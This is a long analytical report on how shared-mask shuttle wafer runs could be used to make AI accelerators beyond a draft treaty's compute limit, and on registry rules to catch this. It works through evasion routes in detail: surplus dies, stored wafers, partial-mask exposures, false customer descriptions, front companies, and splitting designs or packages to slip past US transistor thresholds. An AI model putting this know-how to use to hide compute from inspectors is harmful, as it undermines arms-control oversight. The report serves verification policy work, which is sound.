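US export rules rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The H100's rating is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The draft treaty's limit is also 15,824 trillion operations per second, but this is a coincidence, because the treaty's figure is the combined speed of 16 H100s.

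The H100's die measures about 814 mm², which works out at a rating of 19.4 per square millimetre. The output of a shared mask set is then

H100-equivalents = wafers × fields × slot area × yield × rating per mm² ÷ 15,824

"Fields" is the number of full fields on each wafer, and "yield" is the fraction of printed copies that come off the wafer whole and work. The formula assumes each field contains one copy of the design.

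The earlier example's figure of 60 fields per wafer is fair. A 300 mm wafer with an unusable 3 mm rim fits 57, 58, 60 or 64 full-size fields, depending on which of four symmetrical positions the fab chooses for the grid.

For a 100 mm² slot at full yield, one wafer gives

60 × 100 × 1 × 19.4 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 7.4 H100-equivalents

Three wafers would therefore exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, while reaching 1,000 would take 136. A 5 mm² slot yields only 0.37 H100-equivalents per wafer, or about 9 from a standard lot of 25 wafers. One such lot would exceed the limit if the slot were larger than about 8.7 mm².

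The 280 surplus copies of C came from eight wafers. Their computing power depends on the size of C, which the example left open:

| Area of C | 280 surplus dies | All 480 printed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm² | 1.7 H100-equivalents | 2.9 |
| 25 mm² | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| 50 mm² | 17.2 | 29.5 |
| 100 mm² | 34.4 | 59.0 |

The surplus alone exceeds the limit if C is larger than about 47 mm². At 100 mm², the 200 dies that C's customer openly ordered would also exceed it, with nearly 25 H100-equivalents. An ordinary shuttle order for a large slot can therefore be enough for a covered cluster, even when no die is missing.

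### Defects, small dies and older processes

The plan would still work despite defects. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives 0.09 defects per square centimetre as an example value for 7 nm. At that density, 91% of 100 mm² dies would work, and the surplus would fall from 34 to 31 H100-equivalents. If half of the dies failed, the surplus would still be 17. At that failure rate, the company would need five wafers to pass 16 H100-equivalents and 272 to reach 1,000.

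Sawing the wafer into chips need not reduce the yield much either. Copies of one design line up with each other across the wafer, so a cheat who controls the dicing plan can cut out every copy of the accelerator intact and let the cuts destroy the neighbouring chips.

The rating per square millimetre is a weaker assumption, because a small die still needs its own memory connections and contacts. Occamy, a research accelerator from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, has two dies of 73 mm² each. *Occamy* (2024) reports that computing circuits cover 51.5 of its 146 mm², or 35%, compared with 632 of 826 mm², or 77%, in NVIDIA's A100. *Occamy* (2025) reports that the memory interface alone takes up a quarter of each die.

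Very small dies can lose even more space to contacts. wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing* describes a 9.94 mm² die, made in an old 180 nm process, that has 5.02 mm² left for the circuit after the standard ring of contact pads. Contacts take less space in newer processes, but the estimate of 9 H100-equivalents from a 5 mm² slot is still probably too high.

The manufacturing process matters more, because the H100 belongs to TSMC's 5 nm generation and Europractice's shuttles stop at 7 nm. The next table assumes a 100 mm² slot at full yield and applies the rated speed per square millimetre of four real accelerators. It uses 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for NVIDIA's A100 and 125 trillion for NVIDIA's V100, which has an 815 mm² die. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) reports that Occamy reaches 3.072 trillion.

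| As dense as | Process | Rating per mm² | H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafers to pass 16 | Wafers to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 nm class | 19.4 | 7.4 | 3 | 136 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 6.0 | 2.3 | 7 | about 440 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 2.5 | 0.93 | 18 | about 1,070 |
| Occamy | 12 nm | 0.34 | 0.13 | 126 | about 7,800 |

The V100 and Occamy both use 12 nm processes, but the V100 has about seven times the 16-bit performance per square millimetre. NVIDIA filled it with circuits for multiplying matrices, whereas Occamy's designers also wanted high-precision scientific computing. An inspector who knew only the process and the slot area could therefore misjudge a chip's 16-bit performance by a factor of seven.

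### What a large slot would cost

A cheat would first have to find a slot of 100 mm². On some of GlobalFoundries' older processes, Europractice accepts dies with edges of up to 11 mm, which allows 121 mm². For the 12 nm process, its price list gives a minimum charge equivalent to 4 mm² but no maximum size.

The next table applies Europractice's 2026 prices to a small slot and a large one. The university prices come from Europractice's *TSMC University FinFET Program*.

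| Process | Price of 5 mm² | Price of 100 mm² if the rate stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm, standard price | €137,500 | €2.75 million |
| TSMC 16 nm small slots, standard price | €144,000 | €2.83 million |
| TSMC 16 nm, universities only | €74,000 | €1.45 million |
| TSMC 7 nm, universities only | €121,000 | €2.39 million |

These prices can change quickly. Europractice listed the 12 nm process at €31,240 per square millimetre earlier in 2026 and now lists it at €27,500, or €25,000 for customers who qualify for a discount. American prices are similar. *Chipstitch* (Kim, Yarzada and colleagues, 2025) gives $23,000 per square millimetre for TSMC's 16 nm process through Muse and $20,000 for Intel's.

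The figures for 100 mm² are much less reliable than those for 5 mm². At €27,500 per square millimetre, a full exposure field would cost €23.6 million, but a mask set for 14 or 16 nm cost around $4 million in 2016. A customer who wanted a large part of the field would either negotiate a lower rate or buy its own masks. Some foundries charge less for extra area. STMicroelectronics, for example, charges €9,000 per square millimetre for small slots in a 28 nm process, €6,750 for the area between 2 and 10 mm², and a lower rate beyond that. Space is also a problem, because a 100 mm² slot takes as much space as 25 slots of 4 mm², and TSMC's shuttles are often full.

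A small cluster of sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and even a heavily discounted slot on a shared mask set would probably cost more than that. A slot would therefore appeal only to somebody who could not buy chips without inspectors finding out.

A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the same price per chip. Wccftech's *TSMC 2nm CyberShuttle service to start in April will reduce wafer costs* gives an estimate of $30,000 per 2 nm wafer, which would put the 136 shared wafers at about $4 million. The company would also have to pay for the slot, the design work, the memory and the packaging, but it could plausibly still save money. So the savings become attractive only when the run is too large to pass for a prototype order.

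### How a prototype run becomes a production run

After the first wafers are finished, the fab can reuse the masks to print thousands more, so the seller sets the limit on quantity. X-FAB includes 50 dies in the price of a slot and sells at most 50 more, at €25 each, according to Europractice. The seller wafer.space offers 1,000 dies per slot, at $7,500 for a full-size slot. A thousand dies of 100 mm², if they were as dense as an H100, would amount to 123 H100-equivalents. Tech Design Forum says that orders on shared wafers can cover an initial production run.

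Shuttle operators could also plan for production from the start. Kahng, Mandoiu and colleagues studied what to do when customers may order between 100 and 20,000 dies after the masks are ready, in *Multi-Project Reticle Design and Wafer Dicing under Uncertain Demand*. They used six CMP runs with 12 to 31 designs each and simulated random orders.

Their main method puts several copies of a popular design in the field. The best version starts with a number of copies proportional to the square root of the expected demand, then adds or removes rows and columns of copies while it searches for a good layout. On average, it needed 28% fewer wafers than the layouts by CMP's engineers when orders clustered around the middle of the range, and 33% fewer when every order size in the range was equally likely. In the second case, the average for the run with 31 designs fell from 102 wafers to 61.

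For a registry, the number of copies of a design in the reticle field is as important as the number of wafers. Two copies of a 100 mm² accelerator in the field would double its output to about 15 H100-equivalents per wafer, and an inspector who assumed one copy per slot would miss half of that output.

CERN's ATLAS particle detector contains chips from a field of this kind. According to *The New Small Wheel electronics* (2023), the field has two copies of the VMM3a chip and one each of several others. An 8-inch wafer carries 86 fields, but those around the rim are unusable. Each wafer gives 113 copies of the VMM3a and 62 to 66 of each of four chips that appear once in the field, although the exact numbers depend on the cuts. One of those four is an older version of another, which the designers included in case the new version failed, so even a well-documented production run can leave working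 dies that nobody needs.

#### Wafers in storage

Kahng and colleagues also suggest printing a large lot in advance and cutting the wafers only as orders arrive. They consider this particularly useful when one company owns all the designs on the masks. A simple version of the method cuts just enough wafers for each order and keeps the leftover dies for the next one. When orders arrived one at a time and all sizes were equally likely, this version used 37% more wafers than a planner who knew every order beforehand would have used. A version that also considered past orders used 17% more.

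This gives an honest company a good reason to keep both uncut wafers and loose dies, so inspectors can't treat a stock of either as proof of cheating. It also lets a dishonest company keep uncut wafers for years before cutting them. Three uncut wafers with a 100 mm² accelerator hold 22 H100-equivalents.

#### Printing only part of the mask

A scanner has movable blades that control how much of the mask the light reaches. Fabs already use them for multi-layer masks, and could also close them around one slot on a shuttle mask to fill whole wafers with one customer's design.

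About 500 copies of a 10 by 10 mm slot would fit on a wafer, even with 1 mm gaps between them. That is about 61 H100-equivalents per wafer, eight times as many as with the full field, so 17 wafers would be enough for 1,000. Strips of the neighbouring designs would probably print in the gaps, because the blades cast a slightly blurred shadow and the lane around a slot is narrow. These strips would not stop someone from cheating, because the saw would remove them when it cut the wafer into chips.

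The scanner would need about 500 exposures per layer instead of 60, which would slow production and show up in its log. Inspectors therefore need to know both the position and the blade setting of every exposure.

#### When a dedicated mask set becomes cheaper

A company that makes enough chips will eventually save money by buying its own masks. Lin and colleagues calculate the cost of a shared run as

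total cost = masks + wafers × (exposures per wafer + other processing per wafer)

Their test case with ten designs needs 1,740 dies. With the cheapest layout, the run costs about $380,000, most of it for masks. If every customer orders 50 times as many dies, the cost rises to only about $1.6 million, because extra dies are cheap once the masks are paid for.

Wu and Lin (2005) concluded in *Multiple project wafers for medium-volume IC production* that shared masks can make sense beyond prototyping. In *Reticle Design for Minimizing Multiproject Wafer Production Cost*, Tsai, Lin and Wu (2007) put the cutoff between a few thousand and tens of thousands of dies, depending on the design. For comparison, 1,000 H100-equivalents would require 8,140 dies of 100 mm².

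A rough calculation gives a similar range, even though prices have changed a lot since 2007. A dedicated field could hold eight copies of a 100 mm² die, or 480 per wafer instead of 60. At $30,000 per wafer, each die would then cost $62.50 instead of $500. If the company's own masks cost $10 million and the slot would have cost $2.5 million, the company would recover the extra $7.5 million after about 17,000 dies, or 2,100 H100-equivalents. The wafer price is an estimate for 2 nm, while the mask price is for 7 nm. Using the lower 7 nm wafer price would raise the cutoff.

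So cost alone would not force a cheat to switch from shared masks to a dedicated set before it had made 1,000 H100-equivalents. But making that many would take 136 wafers with the shared masks and only 17 with the dedicated set, so using the shared masks would make the run much more conspicuous.

### Memory, packaging and wafer counts

The main objection to worrying about shuttle masks is that other evidence would reveal a large run. Even if inspectors knew nothing about the design, 136 wafers would look odd on a run that should need eight.

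The memory would be even harder to hide. AI accelerators usually need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor in the same package. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the A100 as one processor die with six stacks. An H100 uses five for its 80 GB, so 1,000 H100-equivalents with the same amount of memory would need 5,000 stacks. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. The draft treaty would also monitor memory fabs and packaging plants, so a cheat would have to deceive inspectors at several sites.

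For a run of 1,000 H100-equivalents, this objection is convincing as long as the monitoring works, but it is less convincing if a legitimate order accounts for the wafers. In the earlier example, a partner's order for 3,000 harmless chips required 50 wafers, which also carried 3,000 copies of C. If C were a 100 mm² accelerator as dense as an H100, those copies would amount to 369 H100-equivalents. The wafer count would look normal, so the scheme could be detected only through the memory and packaging.

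The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents leaves much less to notice. Reaching it takes about 131 dies of 100 mm², with 80 memory stacks to match the H100's memory, or 131 if every die has its own stack.

Small teams can already obtain this kind of packaging. *Occamy* describes a system with two dies, each beside a stack of Micron memory on an interposer, a thin silicon base whose wiring connects the die to the memory. According to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy*, a team of fewer than 25 people taped out the computing die less than 15 months after the project started. The team had help because the project was also meant to showcase technology from GlobalFoundries, Micron and the memory-interface company Rambus.

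Other parts of the process are sold in small quantities. Europractice offers solder bumps on all of TSMC's 300 mm processes and lists shared runs for interposers. IHP's interposer costs €900 per square millimetre, though its four metal layers may be too coarse for high-bandwidth memory. NHanced Semi (2025), an American packaging company, charges $230,000 to bond up to 100 dies onto wafers, so two such orders would cover 131 dies. This shows that advanced packaging companies accept orders of this size, though the service doesn't include everything needed to make an AI accelerator.

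### Accelerators without special memory

The objection also depends on the accelerator needing high-bandwidth memory, which some designs don't need. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, has 24 GB of ordinary graphics memory in separate packages on a circuit board. Its rating (about 5,285), memory and memory speed are each roughly a third of the H100's, so three cards come close to one H100 on these measures. In the more precise mode that most AI training uses, the card is only about a sixth as fast as an H100. Its links to other chips are also much slower, which makes it awkward to train a large model on many cards.

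The card's processor is rated at about 8.7 per square millimetre. At that density, a 100 mm² slot gives 3.3 H100-equivalents per wafer at full yield, so five wafers exceed the limit of 16. Companies mass-produce graphics memory for consumer products, and attaching it takes no advanced packaging. Inspectors who watched only high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging plants would miss such a cluster.

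A designer could also leave out external memory and keep all data on the processor die. Graphcore's second-generation AI processor, made at 7 nm, has 900 MB of memory on an 823 mm² die. At that density, 131 dies of 100 mm² would hold about 14 GB in total.

That is too little for the training runs the draft treaty would monitor. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters takes

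6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations

For 10²² operations, the number of parameters N is about 9 billion. Standard training methods need around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 146 GB, which is ten times what the dies could hold. A cluster without external memory could run small models or train much smaller ones, but a training run of this size would need at least ordinary memory chips.

Tracking memory and packaging is a good way to detect a production run of 1,000 H100-equivalents with high-bandwidth memory. It is much less reliable for a cluster near the limit, especially one with graphics memory, so the treaty would have to rely on somebody noticing the slot on the shared mask set.

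A lone customer would find it hard to avoid this, because TSMC reviews access to its 7 nm process and a single design that takes up an eighth of the field would stand out among slots of a few square millimetres. But the people most likely to notice work for the foundry or the broker. If the foundry is helping the customer, by choice or on its government's orders, only inspectors are left to object.

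### Testing one core

A company can also benefit from a shuttle run without making enough chips to provide significant computing power. AI processors consist largely of identical cores, so a designer can test one core on a shuttle and later put a hundred copies of it on a dedicated mask set.

*Occamy* gives the area of one A100 core as 5.9 mm². A slot of that size costs about €142,000 at TSMC's university price for 7 nm. A hundred dies with one such core each would together have less than a third of the computing power of a single H100. One of Occamy's computing clusters measures about 1 mm² and fits into TSMC's smallest 16 nm slot, which costs about €31,000.

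Even smaller tests may soon be possible. Kim and colleagues propose fitting many experimental circuits into one die, each with its own power switch so that researchers can measure it separately. They estimate that about 350 projects could share a 4 mm² die in Intel's 16 nm process, at $200 for a circuit of 0.01 mm². So far they have shown this only in finished layouts, not in silicon. If it works, a customer could test a matrix multiplier of 0.01 mm², which is smaller than any plausible limit on slot area.

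How much of the test carries over depends on where the company makes the final chip. In another plant with the same process, the company can reuse the core's layout almost unchanged. At a different foundry, engineers can keep the logic and what they learned from the measurements, but they have to redo the layout, so inspectors who compared the two layouts shape by shape would find no match.

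## False descriptions and customers behind intermediaries

Foundry or broker staff can judge a suspicious slot only by what they know about the customer, and on a shuttle run, several companies each hold part of that information.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer named on the order | Its own circuit, and who asked for the chips | The contents of licensed blocks |
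| Broker | The customer's name, the file it submitted and what it says about the chip | Who is behind the customer, and the merged layout |
| Foundry | The complete layout of every slot | The chip's purpose, and sometimes the customer's identity |
| Packaging company | Which dies go into each package | What the dies do, and who designed them |

A design-service firm, which turns other companies' circuits into finished layouts, can become another intermediary by ordering the chips in its own name. TSMC itself approves access at 7 nm, but it can't tell from a customer's name whether the customer is acting for someone else.

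This matters most when a slot's description is false, because the layout still matches the registry and inspectors rely on someone having checked the customer and the description.

### What brokers check now

Under Europractice's *Terms & Conditions*, a customer registers the design online, chooses a partner institute to handle it and sends that institute a signed summary. The customer must also complete any questionnaire that the institute needs to decide whether the chip is a dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. The institute delivers a chip that needs an export licence only if the authorities grant one.

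The customer promises not to use the run for weapons of mass destruction, for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo (the terms name China), or for terrorism, cyber-surveillance or human rights violations. It also promises not to re-export the chips to anyone it knows or suspects is involved in these activities. Ordering an AI accelerator for an undeclared civilian data centre might not break any of these promises.

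The export paperwork can come before the design is finished. According to Europractice, customers of the foundry IHP must submit registration and export-control information on the same day, but the final layout is due up to two weeks later. The chip's final area may differ from the registered area by no more than 5%, but the schedule sets no limit on changes to the circuit. IHP's processes are too old for competitive AI chips, but the same order of steps would be a weakness at 7 nm.

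Some rules depend on the type of customer. IHP reserves its lowest prices for universities and research institutes in the EU that make chips for teaching or publicly funded research. GlobalFoundries lets only universities and research institutes buy the small slots that Europractice resells. To apply these rules, the broker has to establish what kind of organisation each customer is, which makes it harder for an invented company to take part.

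One of the broker's technical checks compares the layout with the customer's circuit diagram, but the customer supplies both, so an accelerator passes if its diagram also shows an accelerator. Customers must guarantee that their designs infringe nobody's rights. That may deter thieves, since the owner of a stolen design would complain, but a company that lends its design to a front would keep quiet.

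Checks on customers elsewhere in the chip trade have similar limits. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say these checks mostly consist of collecting names, addresses, incorporation dates, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk cases, they propose that exporters also identify a customer's owners and top managers and screen them against sanctions lists. They rate such checks as medium in effectiveness, and rate comparing the stated use with the customer's line of business as low.

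A determined cheat can also fake hardware and identities, not just documents. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who were accused of scheming to smuggle chips to China. Inspectors were allegedly shown non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, of servers that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

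A name can also conceal a university, though universities, which Europractice mainly serves, may look like safer customers. In 2025 Cadence, a maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty to exporting design tools without a licence. US authorities said it had reason to know that its customer Central South CAD Center was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Even after Cadence's lawyers had spotted the link and worked to drop the customer, exports went to another organisation associated with it. The penalties and forfeitures totalled $140 million.

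### Sophgo's order and Huawei's processor

The main evidence that a false customer can get AI dies from a well-known fab is a TSMC case that involved ordinary mass production, not a shuttle run.

TSMC says it stopped all shipments to the Chinese technology group Huawei in mid-September 2020, according to Taiwan News. US sanctions had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, could still order from TSMC. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC, according to TechSpot. TSMC reportedly made nearly three million dies from these designs, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei AI*.

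In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI accelerator and found a TSMC die inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Reuters' sources said the die matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo (The Japan Times, 2025). TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. The foundry had also received a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's processor, according to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, so somebody there could evidently recognise such a design.

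TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or finer to China if they could be used for AI. In January 2025 the US government blacklisted Sophgo over the TSMC dies in Huawei's processor, according to Verdict. That month the government added 16 companies to its Entity List, a list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and gave the risk of diversion to Huawei as one reason, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

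The companies deny wrongdoing. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Sophgo said it had given TSMC evidence that it was not involved. Huawei denied bringing the 910B to market. The account of how the design reached TSMC therefore depends on anonymous sources, but the TSMC die in the accelerator is physical evidence.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, since fines can reach twice the value of the transactions. TSMC had apparently paid no such penalty by mid-2026. Miller & Chevalier's review of enforcement up to June mentions no settlement with the company. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for other violations, which Miller & Chevalier describe as the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the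 US export control agency. The highest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, so a billion-dollar fine for TSMC would have put Applied Materials third.

Other Chinese designers are still affected. In November 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules flag* (Morales, 2026) reported that TSMC had paused shipments of 16 and 14 nm chips to Chinese companies. Under the US rules, fabs can no longer rely on the performance figures their customers supply.

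An accurate count of the wafers would have revealed nothing, which is the most worrying part of the case for a registry. If each wafer held 60 to 100 of these dies, TSMC printed between 30,000 and 50,000 wafers, and a customer had ordered all of them. TSMC also had the complete layout. A registry entry in Sophgo's name would have matched the masks and the silicon, and would have been wrong only about who the real customer was.

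Three million dies is 15,000 times a shuttle order of 200, so a false customer could not get that quantity from a shuttle run. It could get enough dies for a prototype or a small cluster, but to supply a product like the 910B it would have to switch to dedicated masks, and that order would look very different from a shuttle order.

Discovery would be less likely, however. TechInsights could take apart a 910B because Huawei had made many of them. A hundred dies in a private laboratory would probably never reach a research firm, so inspectors would have to find them. A shuttle broker also puts another company between the foundry and the real customer. But so few universities prototype at 7 nm through Europractice that its staff could examine each university closely.

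### The US rule for foundries

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* changed what foundries must assume about their customers' chips. The rule is a working alternative to reading the chips' designs.

The strictest US category covers data-centre chips with a rating (speed times number of bits) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the rating per square millimetre is at least 5.92. The H100 is far above both limits. Foundries previously had to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but the agency found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

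The agency considered design files a poor basis for the rule. Contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing them, and judging a chip's performance from its file can be hard. It chose measures that companies can verify more easily: the process generation, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry and the packaging company can establish together.

The foundry must now presume that every logic chip made at 16/14 nm or finer, or with non-planar transistors (such as the fin-shaped ones common at these generations), is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome this presumption in three ways:

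- an approved or authorised designer attests to the chip's performance
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors
- an approved packaging company packages the chip and attests to the same limit.

Packages without high-bandwidth memory get a higher limit of 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher limit for 2028. One paragraph applies the presumption to packages below the limits, which contradicts the rest of the rule and is presumably a drafting error.

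To estimate the number of transistors, the foundry or packaging company multiplies the die's area by the highest density the process allows. This can greatly overstate the true number, so in borderline cases the company may use design software to count the transistors in the layout file. It then adds up the figures for all the advanced logic dies in the final package.

The agency initially approved 33 designers, including NVIDIA, Apple and Intel, and 24 packaging companies, including TSMC. Authorised designers face looser requirements. They must have a head office in Taiwan or one of the listed partner countries, have no parent company in China or another embargoed place, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves.

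The foundry fills in a form about each authorised designer, with questions such as whether the company lacks a website, orders more than its size would justify or pays above the market price. It then reports the designer, product names and quantities to the agency every quarter. These reports resemble a small design registry without the layouts. Some of the warning signs would help little with shuttle runs, because an order for 100 dies is plausible for almost any company and every customer pays far more per die than in mass production.

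#### How it applies to shuttle runs

The presumption and its definitions do not mention shuttle runs, and they make no exception for prototypes or small orders. A 7 nm test chip therefore falls under the same presumption as a finished processor.

Most shuttle customers receive bare dies, so the packaging routes don't suit them because there is no final package to attest to. They can send the dies to an approved packaging company first or rely on the designer's attestation. The rule has no category for brokers, so a university that orders through Europractice would presumably have to give its details to TSMC, which would help TSMC learn who designed the chip.

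The looser treatment of authorised designers is due to end on 31 December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from April to that date. After it, a designer has to apply for full approval and keeps authorised status for only 180 days after applying. This could burden a university that makes one advanced chip every few years.

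The rule was still in effect in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. As published, it relied on a worldwide licence requirement for controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the licensing terms in February 2025 and does not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced worldwide licensing. Customers headquartered in China still need licences, so the presumption probably matters much more to them than to a European university.

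The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order. A Chinese company can't be an approved or authorised designer, and TSMC could not have attested to a package that Huawei assembled elsewhere. But a front company in a partner country might qualify as authorised if it hid its connections, and the foundry could then accept its datasheet. A separate US rule would extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but the agency suspended it until 10 November 2026. Even in force, that rule would not cover a front company that belongs to somebody else.

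A treaty between the United States and China could not adopt the lists of trusted companies as they stand, because companies headquartered in China are ineligible. The two governments could more easily agree on the technical measures, since a die's area and process generation are the same whoever owns it.

### Small dies joined in one package

As an example of evasion, the agency describes a customer who orders a die just below the transistor limit and has another company package it into a more powerful product. A shuttle customer could try the same with much smaller dies.

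Suppose a company describes a 100 mm² accelerator as a video processor and obtains 131 working dies, just enough to exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm². At the same density, the accelerator's die has about 9.8 billion, a third of the US limit.

Its rating would be about 1,940, or 19.4 per square millimetre, which is high enough for the strictest category. But chips rated below 4,800 are exempt if their makers do not design or market them for data centres, so the false description takes the die out of the category even if the company reports its performance honestly.

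What happens next depends on who packages the dies:

| What happens to the dies | Transistors per package | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An approved company packages each die separately | 9.8 billion | The chip clears the presumption |
| An approved company puts three dies in each package | 29.5 billion | The chip can clear the presumption, although its rating is about 5,830 |
| An approved company puts four dies in each package | 39.3 billion | The count does not clear the chip |
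| An authorised designer receives bare dies | Nobody has to count | The designer's datasheet can clear each die |
| A designer in China receives bare dies | Nobody can confirm a count | The presumption stands |

The three-die package exceeds the performance limit of 4,800, so it is a controlled chip by law even if its transistor count is low enough to overcome the presumption that it is controlled. A rough estimate from area would probably put the count too high, but the packaging company could count from the layout file instead. The package could also include high-bandwidth memory, since the limit of 30 billion transistors applies with or without it. Forty-four such packages would exceed the treaty's limit.

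Adding up the dies catches the package with four, which is the kind of product the agency worried about. The rules are weaker when an authorised designer receives bare dies, the route that suits shuttle customers best. Under that route, once the foundry has accepted the datasheet for a single die, it has no duty to find out how many will share a package. If the designer later joins ten of them, the result has a rating of about 19,400, more than an H100. The packaging company must make its own assessment before it ships the product, but it too may accept a datasheet from the designer.

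At 7 nm, the transistor limit allows less computing power. NVIDIA's A100 has about 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², so four 100 mm² dies at that density would have about 26 billion. Their combined rating would be around 2,400, and the company would need 105 such packages to reach 16 H100-equivalents.

The transistor count also applies only to a single package. The company could package all 131 dies separately and connect them on circuit boards. The links between them would be slower, but each package would have only a third of the permitted transistors. The draft treaty would still treat 131 such packages in one place as a covered cluster, but inspectors would have to find and identify them.

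## Rules a registry could set for shuttle runs

The US export rule applies to each package separately, but a registry could set rules for a whole shuttle run. The rules compared here are proposals that are not in the draft treaty. The table shows whether each would help inspectors detect or prevent an unregistered slot, a false description or extra dies.

| Rule | Unregistered slot | False description | Extra dies | Who bears the cost |
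|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt shuttle runs entirely | No | No | No | Nobody |
| Register every slot | Yes | Only if somebody reads the layout | No | Foundries and brokers |
| Exempt small slots from review | Yes, if they still need an entry | Only in large slots | No | Customers with large slots |
| Cap the wafers per mask set | No | Limits the damage | Yes, if inspectors count exposures | Customers with large orders |
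| Witness sawing and destroy the surplus | No | No | Yes | Inspectors, and customers who reorder |
| Seal or destroy the masks after the run | No | No | Prevents later printing | Customers who reorder |
| Ban large slots | No | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Designers of large chips |

### Exempting shuttles or registering every slot

Exempting shuttle runs would be the easiest rule to administer, and somewhat reasonable since nearly all AI computing power comes from mass production, but a shuttle run is hard to define. An H100 die takes up 814 of the 858 mm² in a full exposure field, so a chip maker could add a tiny chip from another company beside it and call the result a multi-project wafer. One lot of 25 such wafers would carry 1,500 of the large dies, and about 660 of them would work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

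Nuclear inspectors have faced this kind of gap. According to Baker, an early system for verifying non-proliferation focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

Registering every slot would take little work. TSMC runs at most ten shuttles a month. If each carried 40 slots, the registry would receive up to 4,800 entries a year, or about 13 a day, and the foundry already has the map of the field and all the layouts. Reading the layouts would take much more work. If a specialist needed a week for each one, the registry would need about 100 full-time specialists.

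Inspectors could save much of that work by ignoring old processes. Europractice's January 2026 schedule gives dates for 42 TSMC runs that year, of which seven use 16 or 7 nm and another sixteen use 28 or 22 nm. The 7 nm dates for the second half of the year are left open. A registry could reasonably require an entry for every slot at 28 nm or finer, the draft treaty's definition of an advanced chip, and have inspectors read layouts only at 16 nm or finer. Processes between 0.11 and 0.35 µm accounted for about 43% of Europractice's designs in 2023, and none of those would need an entry under this rule.

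### How small is small enough?

Inspectors could save more work by not reading the layouts of small slots. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 13,000 mm² of working silicon as dense as an H100. Dividing that area by the number of copies printed gives the largest slot whose copies together can't exceed the limit. The next table assumes 60 fields per wafer, one copy per field and no defects.

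| Chip as dense as | Silicon worth 16 H100-equivalents | Largest slot, 8 wafers | Largest slot, 25 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (5 nm class) | 13,000 mm² | 27 mm² | 8.7 mm² |
| A100 (7 nm) | 42,000 mm² | 87 mm² | 28 mm² |
| V100 (12 nm) | 103,000 mm² | 215 mm² | 69 mm² |

An exemption set at these sizes would leave no margin for a second copy in the field or a denser process, and TSMC's shuttles go down to 2 nm. Halving the figure for 25 wafers gives about 4 mm² for the 5 nm class, which would also suit honest customers. Europractice's *Activity Report* (2026) gives the dimensions of 18 ordinary silicon chips that its users prototyped. Thirteen measure about 3.5 mm² or less, and the four at 28 nm or finer are between 1.4 and 2.5 mm². Europractice chose to publish these as success stories, so they may not be typical.

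At 7 nm the same calculation would allow about 14 mm², more than twice the size of one A100 core. A company could therefore test the core of a new AI processor without anybody reading the layout. No exemption based on computing power can prevent this, because one core has very little. The registry could deny the exemption to any slot whose stated purpose is AI, but that wouldn't stop somebody who lies about the purpose.

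#### Splitting a design

Customers can easily evade a size limit that applies to each slot separately. On a run of 25 wafers, a 4 mm² slot as dense as an H100 yields up to 7.4 H100-equivalents. A customer who buys three such slots, either on one run or across three runs, gets up to 22.

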